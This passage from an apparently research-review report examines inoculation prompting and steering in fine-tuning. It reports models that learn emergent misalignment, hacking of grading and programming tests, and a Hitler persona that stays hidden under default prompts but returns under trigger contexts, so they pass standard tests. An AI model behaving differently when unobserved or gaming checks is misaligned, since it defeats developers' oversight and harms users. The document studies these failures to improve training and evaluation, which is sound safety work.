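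This shows that prompts can work in a realistic training pipeline, but it's a weak test of the formula. A stronger test would measure the boost from each prompt beforehand and check whether it predicts how much of the trait remains. Also, 95 per cent of the data were not rewritten, so the remedies were helped by many answers without the planted trait. A trainer with only the Spanish records would not have those answers.

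Results were less encouraging for the dataset's own flaws. DPO on Dolci made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Inoculation prompting didn't consistently improve this, and often didn't help at all, so Bhalla and colleagues left the method out of that comparison. In another experiment, they tried to prevent one formatting habit at a time, such as bold type, tables or emoji. Most methods also reduced the other habits, as one would expect when the concepts aren't independent.

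### What cues do to the loss and the gradient

Grant and colleagues compared steering and prompts on malicious answers, matching the two methods by how much each kept the model from learning capitals. They used the smallest set of prompts that still let the model learn at least half of the capitals, which contained three prompts. The closest match with steering was at strength 2. On the questions used for this matching, the malice scores were 31.5 with prompts and 37.5 with steering, compared with 91.9 with no defence.

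The table gives results for other settings, on a separate set of questions.

| Cue during training | Malice score | Capitals (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| one fixed prompt | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| three prompts | 32.7 | 50.1 |
| ten prompts | 81.4 | 97.3 |
| steering, strength 1 | 61.1 | 96.5 |
| steering, strength 2 | 32.5 | 57.9 |
| steering, strength 3 | 18.4 | 11.5 |
| steering, strength 9 | 1.4 | 11.0 |

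Grant and colleagues then measured the untrained model's loss on the malicious answers. The loss was 3.70 per token without a cue and 3.36 with the prompts, so the prompts did make the data less surprising. Neutral prompts raised it slightly, to 3.83. Weak steering lowered the loss, which reached its minimum at a strength of 0.75 and then rose. At strength 2 it was 3.97, about the same as with a random vector of the same length. Yet the protection kept improving as steering got stronger, with the malice score after training falling from 63.3 at strength 1 to 33.3 at strength 2 and 2.8 at strength 9.

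The chain rule explains how steering can work while raising the loss. If ε is the steering strength, v the vector and hₜ the model's activations at token t, then

dL/dε = Σₜ ⟨∇L(hₜ), v⟩

The left side is how fast the loss rises as steering gets stronger. The right side adds up, over all tokens, the part of the gradient that lies along the vector. As long as the data contain more malice than the vector supplies, stronger steering lowers the loss, and training pushes the activations towards malice. Once steering is stronger than the value that minimizes the loss, the vector supplies too much malice, and training pushes the activations away from it. This is the overshoot described earlier, where λ is above 1/β in the formula.

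Direct measurements of the gradient agree with this. Grant and colleagues computed the cosine between the direction in which training pushes the activations and the malice vector. A positive value means training promotes malice. The average was 0.0122 with no defence, 0.0145 with neutral prompts, 0.0023 with the malicious prompts and −0.0214 with steering. The values are small because the activations have thousands of dimensions.

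To test whether prompts work by removing the push towards malice, the researchers altered the gradient directly, at every layer and every token, during one pass through the data. The table shows the malice scores after training.

| Push along the malice direction | No defence | Steering | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
| always away from malice | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| always towards malice | 96.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
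| removed | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |

The direction of the push matters. Forcing it towards malice made a model malicious even when the training answers were harmless, with a score of 97.7. But removing the push hardly changed the undefended model, which evidently learned malice by other routes, and made no difference to the model trained with prompts. The protection that prompts give therefore doesn't depend on this one direction. This result doesn't rule out gradient starvation, which is a claim about the error as a whole, but a near-zero reading along the malice vector isn't good evidence for it either.

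The forced updates can make the model's answers incoherent. Without a defence, pushing the model towards malice cut the coherence of its answers from 89.4 to 31.0, and pushing in either direction for more than one pass made it produce nonsense.

### Six predictions

The formula for explaining away and gradient starvation both imply that a cue leaves less to learn, but their predictions sometimes differ. The formula depends on the cue's effect before training. In the worked example of gradient starvation, a cue that starts with no effect can still take a share of the learning because it is present in the examples. The table compares the two theories' predictions, which are inferences; the researchers don't state them in this form.

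| Prediction | Explaining away | Gradient starvation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cue that elicits the trait more strongly suppresses it more | yes | yes | mostly holds |
| A working cue lowers the starting loss | yes | yes | holds for prompts and adapters, fails for strong steering |
| An arbitrary cue gives no protection | yes | no | mixed |
| A constant cue works better than a varied one | no | yes | holds |
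| Longer training brings leakage | no prediction | yes | holds, at very different speeds |
| A cue spares the traits it doesn't describe | yes, if the traits are independent | no | depends on the training recipe |

**Stronger elicitation.** Wichers and colleagues found correlations from 0.57 to 0.90, which support the prediction that stronger elicitation gives better protection. Elicitation is most useful for ruling out poor candidates. In their sycophancy experiment, instructions that didn't raise sycophancy before training gave no protection, but neither did some that raised it. With Mixtral, however, showing the model an example of a hack produced no hacking before training and still protected well. Grant and colleagues found a clearer exception with a vector for talking like a pirate. Adding it to Qwen3-4B produced no pirate speech, yet adding it during fine-tuning reduced the trait from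 95.2 to 2.5. A cue can therefore work without visibly eliciting the trait, which is a problem for any account based on outputs alone.

Riché and colleagues found that their adapters lowered the starting loss, as Grant and colleagues found with prompts. But the size of the drop poorly predicts how well the model is protected. On Qwen2.5-14B, a set of ten prompts lowered the loss by 0.63 and left a malice score of 64.1, while a single prompt lowered it by 0.68 and left a score of 0.9. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single prompt also left a score of 0.9, though it lowered the loss by only 0.14. Averaging the loss over all tokens may hide the relevant change, since a few words at the start of an answer could determine whether the rest is malicious. Grant and colleagues leave measuring the loss on those tokens to future work.

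**Arbitrary cues** did almost nothing in the main experiments of Grant and colleagues. Random facts, such as a sentence about the potassium in bananas, left 97 per cent of the undefended model's malice, and neutral instructions left 95 per cent. This favours explaining away. However, Riché and Warncke found that some irrelevant prompts did suppress traits, and Grant and colleagues found signs of something similar in their own models. They had trained all of these models with the system prompt "You are an LLM chatbot." When they tested with Qwen's default system prompt instead, the malice score fell from 31.6 to 1.2 for the model trained with malicious prompts and from 33.3 to 4.8 for the steered model. The undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Much of the malice the defended models learned was therefore tied to the wording of the training context.

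Prompts about a different trait had unpredictable effects. Single prompts asking for sycophancy left malice scores ranging from 12.1 to 84.0, and neither theory predicts which of these prompts should work.

The malice score rose with the number of prompts, from 1.7 with one fixed prompt to 31.6 with three and 75.7 with ten. Weak prompts in the larger sets can't fully explain this increase, because mixing prompts also raised the score for sycophancy, even when all the prompts were strong. Grant and colleagues tested four strong sycophancy prompts separately and got scores between 2.4 and 14.1, but when they mixed the four, the score was 52.6.

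Explaining away doesn't account for this, because each prompt lowers the loss on the examples it accompanies, whatever the other examples contain. Grant and colleagues also found that the average push along the trait direction was no different for a set of prompts than for the individual prompts in it. They suspect that consistency from one training step to the next matters instead.

Gradient starvation does predict it. In the worked example, suppose that n unrelated cues of size k take turns, so each appears in one example out of n. Each cue's weight then grows only 1/n as fast, and the unwanted feature ends up contributing

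z / (1 + k²/n)

For a total score z of 4 and a cue of size 3, this is 0.4 with one cue, 1.0 with three and 2.1 with ten. The prompts in these experiments were related, since they all asked for the same thing in different words. Variety still had a large effect, which suggests that the model was learning to respond to a particular wording and that this learning provided much of the protection.

Varying the wording does more harm than Mateos Salles's results with dates suggested. A hundred different dates still worked as a shortcut, but the thesis tested whether the model used the dates when they were present, not how much it had learned for inputs without them. A trainer who supplies a cue needs to know the latter.

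Longer training weakened the protection from three prompts and from steering. The model trained with three prompts had a malice score of 1.2 after one pass through the malicious data and 31.6 after three passes, in a separate run. With steering, the score rose less, from 23.6 to 33.3. In preliminary experiments, Wichers and colleagues also found that protection weakened with more training. A single fixed prompt held up much better, as gradient starvation would predict for a stronger cue. After three passes, the model trained with that prompt showed 2 per cent of the undefended model's malice on the answers in capitals.

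Prompts asking for one trait also reduced learning of another, which is the most serious difficulty for the idea that a cue absorbs only the trait it describes. On the same data, with the single prompt asking for malice, the model learned only 2 per cent as much capitalisation as it would have without a defence. With a single prompt asking for capitals, which didn't mention malice, it learned 18 per cent as much malice. Neither prompt should make the other trait much more likely, so a lower starting loss doesn't explain the result.

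The neutral prompts let through at least 94 per cent of the capitals by the end of training, which counts against the explanation that a cue absorbs a share of every trait. A strong request may instead put the model into a distinctive internal state, so that whatever it learns there stays partly attached to that state, while a neutral prompt such as a fact about bananas changes the state little. This is a guess, but *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found correlational evidence that fits it. Prompts brought a suppressed trait back more strongly when they produced internal states closer to those of the training context.

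The training recipe can largely determine how selective a prompt is. Grant and colleagues repeated Tan and colleagues' experiment with Spanish and capitals, using the line "You always speak in Spanish." and answers translated into Spanish. The prompt blocked the Spanish in every run. The table shows how much of the capitalisation survived, as a share of what an undefended model learned.

| Training answers | Recipe | Capitals retained (per cent) |
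|---|---|---|
| translated | Grant and colleagues, loss on all tokens | 35 |
| translated | the same, loss on the answer only | 92 |
| translated | Tan and colleagues | 98 |
| the model's own Spanish | Grant and colleagues, loss on all tokens | 3 |
| the model's own Spanish | Tan and colleagues | 58 |

Tan and colleagues use a learning rate ten times as high, a smaller adapter and one training pass instead of three, and they compute the loss only on the answers. Which tokens the loss covered made the largest difference on the translated answers. It made little difference for single prompts on the malicious answers, which the model had also written itself. None of the shortcut theories discussed so far predicts either effect.

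The reverse experiment didn't replicate. Tan and colleagues had reported that the Spanish survived with a line asking for capitals, but the Spanish score fell from 99.3 to 21.5 even with their recipe. Grant and colleagues could not resolve the discrepancy.

### Where the analogy is weak

The researchers themselves draw only some of the connections to shortcut learning. Bhalla and colleagues say that prompts, vectors, filters and corrected rewards all explain away a concept, and Grant and colleagues test that explanation for prompts and vectors. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation may be related to the absorption seen in gradient routing. Wichers and colleagues apply inoculation to a planted spurious correlation. The comparisons with simplicity bias, gradient starvation and products of experts are this report's inferences from similar mathematics and results.

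The theory of shortcuts mostly concerns input features that compete to predict a label. For example, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a two-layer network trained on data where the correct rule is exclusive-or (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), but a simpler linear feature also correlates with the label. The paper proves that the simple feature eventually suppresses the correct one if its correlation with the label is as strong as possible.

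In the Spanish records, by contrast, the answer contains both traits. A researcher can build a test picture in which colour and shape point to different labels, but no equivalent test exists for a line in the prompt and a change in the model's defaults. The restaurant reviews are the closest match to the older work, because a tag in the input predicts the score. They also gave the highest correlation between elicitation and protection, 0.90, though one experiment is not enough to show that the theory works better in such cases. *Spurious Tool Use* falls between the two, since a tag in the input came to trigger an action, a needless web search.

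Unlike a frozen bias-only model, a prompt acts through the weights that training is changing. Bhalla and colleagues' formula measures the prompt's boost on the model before fine-tuning, so this measurement starts to go out of date as soon as training begins.

The effect of a frozen vector changes during training because the network around it adapts. Grant and colleagues found that, with the vector present, the push away from malice shrank from −0.0226 to −0.0040 over the course of training with steering. With the vector removed, the push towards malice grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308. More training on the same data without the vector would therefore initially push towards malice harder than it would have before the steered training.

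Removing a prompt also removes the cue less reliably than removing a patch from a picture does, because other text may put the model into a similar state. A cue outside ordinary language could reduce this problem. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a new label for the unwanted trait and compares its effect on Qwen's internal state with that of 1,040 typed system prompts, none of which reproduced the label's effect.

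Debiasing methods depend on examples that contradict the shortcut. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) studied an image classifier that had come to rely on a small marker connected with cars. Adding the marker to pictures of other things changed 33.5 per cent of the classifier's predictions. After at most 200 further training steps on relevant counterexamples, the marker changed only about 10 per cent, and accuracy on cars had risen from 48.3 to 80.5 per cent. In *Spurious Tool Use*, an extra reward for searching only when necessary had a similar role. It cut needless searches to nearly zero without reducing accuracy.

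Neither the Spanish records nor the malicious answers contain counterexamples, so the success of debiasing is weak evidence that inoculation will work. In mixed data such as Bhalla and colleagues used, it's also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the cue and how much from the clean answers around it.

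## How the separation fails after the cue is removed

When a supplied cue is removed after training, the wanted trait can disappear along with it, or the unwanted trait can come back under prompts that don't ask for it.

### When the wanted trait goes with the cue

Riché and Warncke call a trait conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, the model shows it much more strongly when the prompt contains that pattern than across varied prompts that lack it. The pattern can be an instruction, a stock phrase or just formatting. They contrast conditionalization with an idealised form of inoculation, which affects only the trait the prompt asks for and so depends on the prompt's meaning. Conditionalization can affect every trait in the data, and any fixed pattern can cause it. The line "You always speak in Spanish." is both a request for Spanish and a fixed pattern, so it could have both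 effects.

To tell them apart, they repeated seven experiments from the two original papers on inoculation prompting, using small models. They trained some models with a neutral prompt, some with a fixed inoculation prompt, and some with an irrelevant one, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise." They trained others with thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt or, in the smallest datasets, enough that none appeared more than twice. The irrelevant prompts did not elicit the traits before training, so if one suppresses a trait, the prompt's meaning can't be the reason.

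| Training data | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait | Irrelevant prompts | Fixed inoculation prompt | Rephrased inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to general instructions | French, poetic style | Playfulness, scepticism | suppressed some traits, partly or fully | suppressed both | restored most of the wanted trait and a little of the unwanted one |
| Arithmetic in Spanish capitals | Spanish or capitals | the other one | strengthened both | suppressed both | restored both |
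| Bad medical advice | giving such advice | emergent misalignment | one partly suppressed misalignment only | suppressed both | restored most of both |
| Insecure code | writing such code | emergent misalignment | one suppressed misalignment | one of two suppressed misalignment | restored misalignment |
| Exploits of flawed grading | exploiting grading | emergent misalignment | moderate suppression | suppressed misalignment | restored most of the misalignment |
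| Hacked programming tests | writing such hacks | emergent misalignment | inconclusive | the one asking for such hacks suppressed the wanted trait | inconclusive |
| Reddit arguments | persuasiveness | toxicity | reduced toxicity | reduced toxicity most, on average | reduced toxicity |

Riché and Warncke rate the evidence that fixed inoculation prompts reduce both traits as strong in the first five set-ups. In the set-up that uses answers to general instructions, the researchers trained the baseline model with "Give a response to the following message:" in front of each question, and the inoculated model with "Give a playful response" in its place. They tested both models with the neutral version. Leaving that phrase out of the test was enough for training with either inoculation prompts or irrelevant prompts to suppress both traits completely. The suppression from irrelevant prompts also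 grew with the amount of training data in this set-up, which agrees with the earlier argument that more records of the same kind can't fix conditionalization.

In the three experiments where emergent misalignment appeared, it was usually strongest when the system prompt was the same in training and testing. Training under Qwen's default prompt and testing under "You are a helpful assistant." reduced it noticeably, although the prompts differ only in that the default begins with "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." Varying the system prompt during training may not prevent this dependence on the prompt. A test with no system prompt also lacks the markers that normally enclose one, and the model may have tied a trait to those markers.

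In the Spanish experiment, however, irrelevant prompts made both traits appear more often in general chat but made no difference on new arithmetic problems. When the researchers added source citations to the medical and Reddit answers as a wanted trait, inoculation prompts increased the citations. They suspect that misaligned or toxic models cite fewer sources, so suppressing the unwanted trait also increases citations.

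The evidence has other weaknesses. Each data point comes from a single training run, the paired traits are often correlated, and the test for emergent misalignment differs from the original one. Two of the replications also went poorly. The one using hacked programming tests found no significant misalignment. In the one using Reddit data, the model scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness before fine-tuning, compared with about 0.08 in the original study, so training lowered a score that it had raised in the original. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalization explains part of the benefit of inoculation prompting in at least some cases, but they can't say how much. They still believe most of the effect is genuine inoculation when the method works well.

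### Prompts that describe the whole task

Another confound especially affects the misalignment experiments. A prompt that asks for every trait in the training answers, like "Answer in Spanish capitals", leaves the model almost nothing to learn. The result looks like successful inoculation if the test only checks that the unwanted trait is absent.

Several of the prompts in these experiments have this flaw. In the medical data, for example, the wanted trait is giving harmful advice, and one of the inoculation prompts is an instruction to do that. In the insecure code experiment, the prompt to write insecure code worked, but the prompt describing general misalignment didn't. That experiment therefore gives no clear evidence of selective inoculation. Its results also conflict with those of Tan and colleagues, whose general prompt about malice worked on the same kind of data with larger models.

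### What rephrasing reveals

If varying a prompt's wording restores a trait, the fixed wording was probably responsible for some of the suppression. In the worked example of gradient starvation, suppose each trait starts at 1 per cent and training raises it to 99 per cent, so its score must rise by 9.2. With a fixed cue of size 3, nine tenths of that rise goes into the cue and the rest into the model's default. If training instead rotates through thousands of unrelated prompts, nearly all of the rise goes into the default. The table shows how often the model would show a trait once the prompts are removed.

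| Trait | After one fixed prompt (per cent) | After thousands of prompts (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted, and unaffected by the prompt before training | 2.5 | 99 |
| Unwanted, and already at 95 per cent with the prompt | 1.2 | 5 |
| Unwanted, and only at 10 per cent with the prompt | 1.9 | 90 |

All three traits look suppressed when the prompt is fixed, but varying the prompt shows that only the second is suppressed because of what the prompt asks for. The answers to general instructions resemble the first two rows, since the wanted trait came back and the unwanted one mostly did not. The experiments on insecure code and grading exploits look more like the last row, which suggests that those prompts worked largely because they were fixed.

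Real rephrasings share a meaning, which the model can learn as a cue, so actual results should fall between the two columns. Riché and Warncke add that rephrasing may interfere with genuine inoculation by making the model slower to link the request to the unwanted trait. A trait's return therefore doesn't prove that its suppression was only conditionalization.

### Conflicting results on irrelevant prompts

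Grant and colleagues tested whether irrelevant prompts protect a model from unwanted learning, and found almost no protection under several protocols. They trained on malicious answers in capitals and varied the number of prompts, the length of training and the tokens covered by the loss. They also tried Tan and colleagues' recipe. With neutral instructions or random facts, the model always learned at least 92 per cent as much malice as an undefended one. The prompts reduced the learning of capitalisation a little more at first. In the worst case, the model had learned 72 per cent as much capitalisation as the undefended one after one pass through the data, but most of the gap had closed by the end of training.

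The studies differ in how much of the context changes between training and testing. In their main experiments, Grant and colleagues kept the same system prompt throughout and removed only a sentence from the user's message. In their misalignment experiments, Riché and Warncke put the irrelevant sentence in the system prompt and replaced the entire system prompt for the test. When Grant and colleagues also changed the system prompt for the test, the malice score of models trained with sycophancy prompts fell by 51.1 points, compared with 6.7 points for the undefended model.

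But this can't be the whole explanation. Tan and colleagues used the irrelevant sentence as the entire system prompt during training and replaced it with a different system prompt for the test, and the model still learned all of the malice. In the experiment on general instructions, Riché and Warncke never changed the system prompt, yet irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits.

The kind of trait may matter as well. The malicious answers show the unwanted trait openly, whereas emergent misalignment is a side effect of learning something narrower. A participant in the online discussion of Riché and Warncke's post suggests that conditionalization may weaken such side effects before it weakens traits that the training answers show openly, though nobody has tested this directly. The Spanish records fit this idea, because both groups found that irrelevant facts did no harm there. French and playfulness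 fit less well, since the training answers show them too, though not reliably. When asked for a French and playful answer, the model that wrote the data used French only about three quarters of the time.

The damage to the wanted trait also depends on when training stops. After one pass with three prompts asking for malice, Grant and colleagues' model had learned 9 per cent as much capitalisation as an undefended model. After three passes, it had learned 51 per cent as much. The prompts would therefore seem far less selective to a trainer who stopped after one pass than to one who continued.

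### When the unwanted trait comes back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three looked successful on the usual test questions, but misaligned answers appeared when they asked similar questions with some feature of the training data in the prompt. They call this conditional misalignment. The answers are as broadly harmful as in ordinary emergent misalignment, but appear only in certain contexts.

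In one dataset, a fifth of the recipes were poisonous and contained fish, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. After training on these recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

In a second experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models with and without a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

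| Model | No system prompt, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Python prompt, 20% insecure code | Python prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 | 43.3 |

Nobody supplied a cue in either experiment. The models used features that already separated the bad examples from the good ones, namely fish and the look of code. A trainer who mixes in clean data instead of using an inoculation prompt can therefore have the same problem.

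Fine-tuning on good data afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the Python prompt, about ten times the rate without the prompt but still low.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested the models that had learned insecure code from requests made for teaching purposes. Tan and colleagues had already drawn a few misaligned answers from these models with a prompt about a class. When Dubiński and colleagues wrapped each question in a similar classroom request, the GPT-4.1 models gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, while models trained on secure code almost never did. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3 per cent.

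In a test of inoculation prompting, eight copies of GPT-4.1 were fine-tuned on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The copies behaved well without a system prompt, but prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought misaligned answers back. A prompt that encouraged blunt and politically incorrect answers did so especially often. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code didn't react this way, so the prompts alone don't explain the misaligned answers. The comparison didn't include models trained on insecure code without inoculation, so it can't show whether inoculation made the models more sensitive to these prompts or merely failed to remove a sensitivity created by training on the code.

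### A historical persona

Another experiment includes that comparison. The training data contained 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in a distinctive format. After training, when a question asked for that format, GPT-4.1 said its name was Hitler in 31 per cent of answers and gave misaligned answers to 11 per cent of the usual test questions.

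Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Inoculation failed in one model, which they excluded. Most of the others rarely or never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. They did so nearly every time when the inoculation prompt was restored, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models trained without it.

Other prompts also triggered the persona, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The results varied widely between training runs. With the "be funny" prompt, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90 per cent of the time.

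That request is weaker evidence against inoculation than it seems, because it also raised the rate from 31 to 69 per cent in models trained without inoculation. The inoculation prompt itself provides clearer evidence. It lowered the rate to zero in those models, so it must have become a trigger through training.

A second inoculation prompt, which asked the model to answer personal questions as a famous person from the 20th century might, worked better. Without a system prompt, no model claimed to be Hitler, and 2 per cent of answers were misaligned, compared with 11 per cent without inoculation. The persona appeared only with the inoculation prompt or close paraphrases of it, and removing the term "20th-century" was enough to prevent it.

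Yet some test prompts raised the rate of misaligned answers to 13 per cent. Some of these did not bring back the persona, so a trainer who checked only for the persona would have missed the misalignment. But 13 per cent isn't clearly worse than no inoculation, because models trained without it gave 3 to 19 per cent misaligned answers, depending on the system prompt. The first inoculation prompt helped less. Models trained with it gave 6 per cent misaligned answers when there was no system prompt and 13 per cent when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt.

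The researchers warn against generalizing from two prompts that behaved so differently, but the results show that a trainer can't tell from a prompt's meaning alone whether it will act as a trigger. Other cues have the same problem to varying degrees. O'Brien and colleagues found that ordinary English words could stand in for their quarantine token, while Riché and colleagues found much less leakage with frozen adapters.

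### Similar states and similar words

A prompt's effect inside the model may predict whether it brings back the unwanted behaviour better than its wording or meaning does. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* tested this on two sizes of Qwen2.5. The researchers fine-tuned the models on five kinds of harmful advice, using the prompt about a malicious assistant. Without a system prompt, the smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time on average. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to 48.1 per cent, and many other prompts produced rates in between.

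For each test prompt, the researchers recorded the model's activations at the last token before the answer. They then measured the cosine similarity between these and the average activations at the same point in the training examples. As a baseline, they used a separate text-embedding model to measure how similar the test prompt and the inoculation prompt were in meaning. They repeated this with models trained on answers in capitals and a foreign language, with a prompt that asked for capitals. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and how strongly a prompt brought back the unwanted trait.

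| Unwanted trait | Model size | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7 billion | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14 billion | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | 7 billion | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | 14 billion | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations probably arise because some test prompts told the model not to use capitals. These prompts are worded much like requests for capitals but are unlikely to produce them. Other prompts asked for something like a public announcement, which the model may write in capitals even though the prompt doesn't mention them.

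The comparison somewhat favours the activations. The researchers chose the network layer with the highest correlation, though apparently using a separate set of prompts, and had no such choice to make for the text measure. The test prompts also include open requests for bad advice or capitals, which might make any model show the trait and enter a similar internal state. The high correlations may therefore partly reflect whether a prompt asks for the trait.

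The results are only correlations, so they don't show that a similar internal state causes the trait to return. Researchers could test this by pushing the activations towards the training state without changing the prompt and seeing whether the trait appears. The evidence also covers only two behaviours and one family of models.

### A rule with edges nobody chose

Both failures arise because every inoculated record has the cue, so many rules fit the training data equally well, from "always use capitals" to "use capitals after this exact sentence". The trainer doesn't choose the range of contexts in which the learned rule applies. Dubiński and colleagues make a similar point when they divide the effect of fine-tuning into an unconditional part and a part tied to context. The remedies they tested reduce the unconditional part but don't necessarily remove the part tied to context.

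The worked example can include prompts that only resemble the cue. Take a trait that starts at 1 per cent and that the cue doesn't affect before training. After training with a fixed cue of size 3, its score under a new prompt is

−3.7 + 8.3g

where g is how strongly the prompt activates the same feature as the cue, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for the cue itself. The model shows the trait 2.5 per cent of the time when g is 0, 17 per cent when it is a quarter, 61 per cent when it is a half, and 99 per cent when it is 1.

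If this trait is wanted, the problem is that ordinary prompts are near 0, and if it is unwanted, the problem is that some harmless-looking prompts are near a half. The trainer wants a wide region for the wanted trait and a narrow one for the unwanted trait, but both traits appear with the same cue in the same records. A cue that already produces the unwanted trait leaves the model less of it to learn, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

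The trainer chooses the cue, but the values of g for all other prompts depend on how the model represents them. This would explain why an instruction with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", can act as a trigger. It is about the same subject as the inoculation prompt and uses many of the same words. The image classifiers in the older research behaved similarly. A network that has learned to recognise cows by grass responds to anything it represents as grass, which could include a green carpet.

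Rephrasing widens the region for both traits, so it can't reliably separate them. In the *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* experiments on dangerous sports advice, for example, the English label for the unwanted trait still triggered it after training with rephrased prompts. The debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov probed also kept information about the shortcut, even when their answers no longer relied on it.

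### Does inoculation still help?

Dubiński and colleagues say the remedies may still be beneficial. The remedies often eliminate misalignment in ordinary contexts and reduce how often it appears when a trigger is present.

In the persona experiment, models inoculated with the better of the two prompts gave misaligned answers 2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 13 per cent of the time when a trigger was present. The rate for models trained without inoculation was 11 per cent. If a fraction q of conversations contained a trigger, the average rate after inoculation would be roughly 2 + 11q per cent, which is below 11 per cent unless triggers occur in more than about 82 per cent of conversations. For users who write varied prompts, inoculation would be a clear improvement.

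But contexts aren't always varied. A company that builds a product on a model usually puts the same system prompt in front of every conversation, so q can be close to 0 for one product and close to 1 for another. A coding assistant, for example, works mostly with code, and in the mixed-data experiment a seemingly repaired GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers up to 43 per cent of the time in that context. Someone who wants to misuse a model can also search for triggers.

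Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment by Joseph Bejjani on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. The training prompts that best prevented misalignment once they were removed also brought back the most misalignment when they were restored, with a nearly perfect correlation. A trainer who chooses a prompt only by how well it protects under the default system prompt may therefore be choosing the one that most strongly triggers misalignment.

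The larger danger is that inoculation can improve a model while giving its developer false confidence in it. A model that is misaligned in 11 per cent of its answers will fail any sensible test, and its developer won't release it. But one that is misaligned only in certain contexts may pass, unless the tests are changed to cover those contexts.

### What an adequate evaluation has to include

Testing a model only under its default prompt can't show whether a trait is gone or appears only in certain contexts, so the evaluation has to cover several kinds of prompts. The table gives invented examples for a model trained on the Spanish records with the line about Spanish.

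| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Default | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| The cue itself | "You always speak in Spanish." |
| Paraphrase | "Reply in Spanish every time." |
| Opposite meaning | "You never speak in Spanish." |
| Same structure | "You always speak politely." |
| Shared keyword | "You know a lot about Spanish cooking." |
| Subject of the training data | "You solve arithmetic problems." |
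| Unrelated | "Honey keeps for a very long time." |

Recent work has begun to test this way. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) evaluates models with the inoculation phrase restored, with paraphrases of it, and with generic and persona prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) reports leakage separately for each family of prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait. Its training method pairs clean examples with varied prompts, and the evaluation includes families of prompts that were not used in training. Direct requests for the trait belong in a separate category, because a model that speaks Spanish when asked is only following instructions.

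Interpreting the results requires several comparisons. The original model shows what each prompt does without fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned without the cue shows how much the cue helped under the same test prompt. The insecure-code experiment lacked this comparison. A model trained with an irrelevant prompt shows how much of the protection comes from having any fixed prompt. Riché and Warncke also recommend changing the context between training and testing by the same amount for every model, for example by training the baseline with one system prompt and the inoculated model with another, then testing both with a third. Otherwise the baseline may seem worse only because its test looks more like its training.

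The wanted trait needs the same tests. If the model writes in capitals under the default prompt but stops when a user adds an unrelated sentence, it hasn't learned the trait in a useful way.

The questions should vary in task as well as topic. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment usually transferred most strongly to the kind of task used in training, and that changing the task mattered more than changing the subject. Some questions also allow more misbehaviour than others. Domingues and colleagues point out that misalignment rates depend on the questions, the judge model and the score that counts as misaligned. They also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, so they measure eight kinds of behaviour separately.

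Fine-tuning can also change how well a model follows instructions or how readily it refuses. A reader of Samyani's comparison of prompting and steering noted that either change could distort a test in which the prompt asks for the unwanted trait. For example, a model might seem safe because it has become bad at following instructions. The evaluation should therefore measure both with unrelated requests.

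Several training runs are necessary because the same prompt triggered the Hitler persona anywhere from never to 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. Results should include the worst prompt and the worst run alongside the averages. They should also include scores for individual questions, because in the mixed-data experiments, misalignment on some questions fell as the share of insecure code rose, even though the average went up.

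Even a thorough evaluation covers few of the possible contexts. Dubiński and colleagues asked eight questions 100 times each under every prompt. If none of 800 independent answers is misaligned, the true rate for those questions under that prompt is probably below 0.4 per cent, but that bound does not apply to untested prompts. The training data are the best place to look for other prompts to test, since the triggers in these experiments mostly came from the data's format, its subject or the prompt added to it.

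If the link with hidden states also exists in other models, it could also reduce the compute needed for the search. A trainer could run thousands of candidate prompts through the model without generating answers, rank them by how close their activations are to the training state, and test the closest ones first.

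## When the model generates its own training data

Most of the experiments so far used fixed training answers, so a cue could change only what the model learned from them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, several for each task. A reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A cue in the prompt therefore also affects which answers the model is trained on. A request to cheat makes the model cheat more, and training reinforces the cheating if it scores well.

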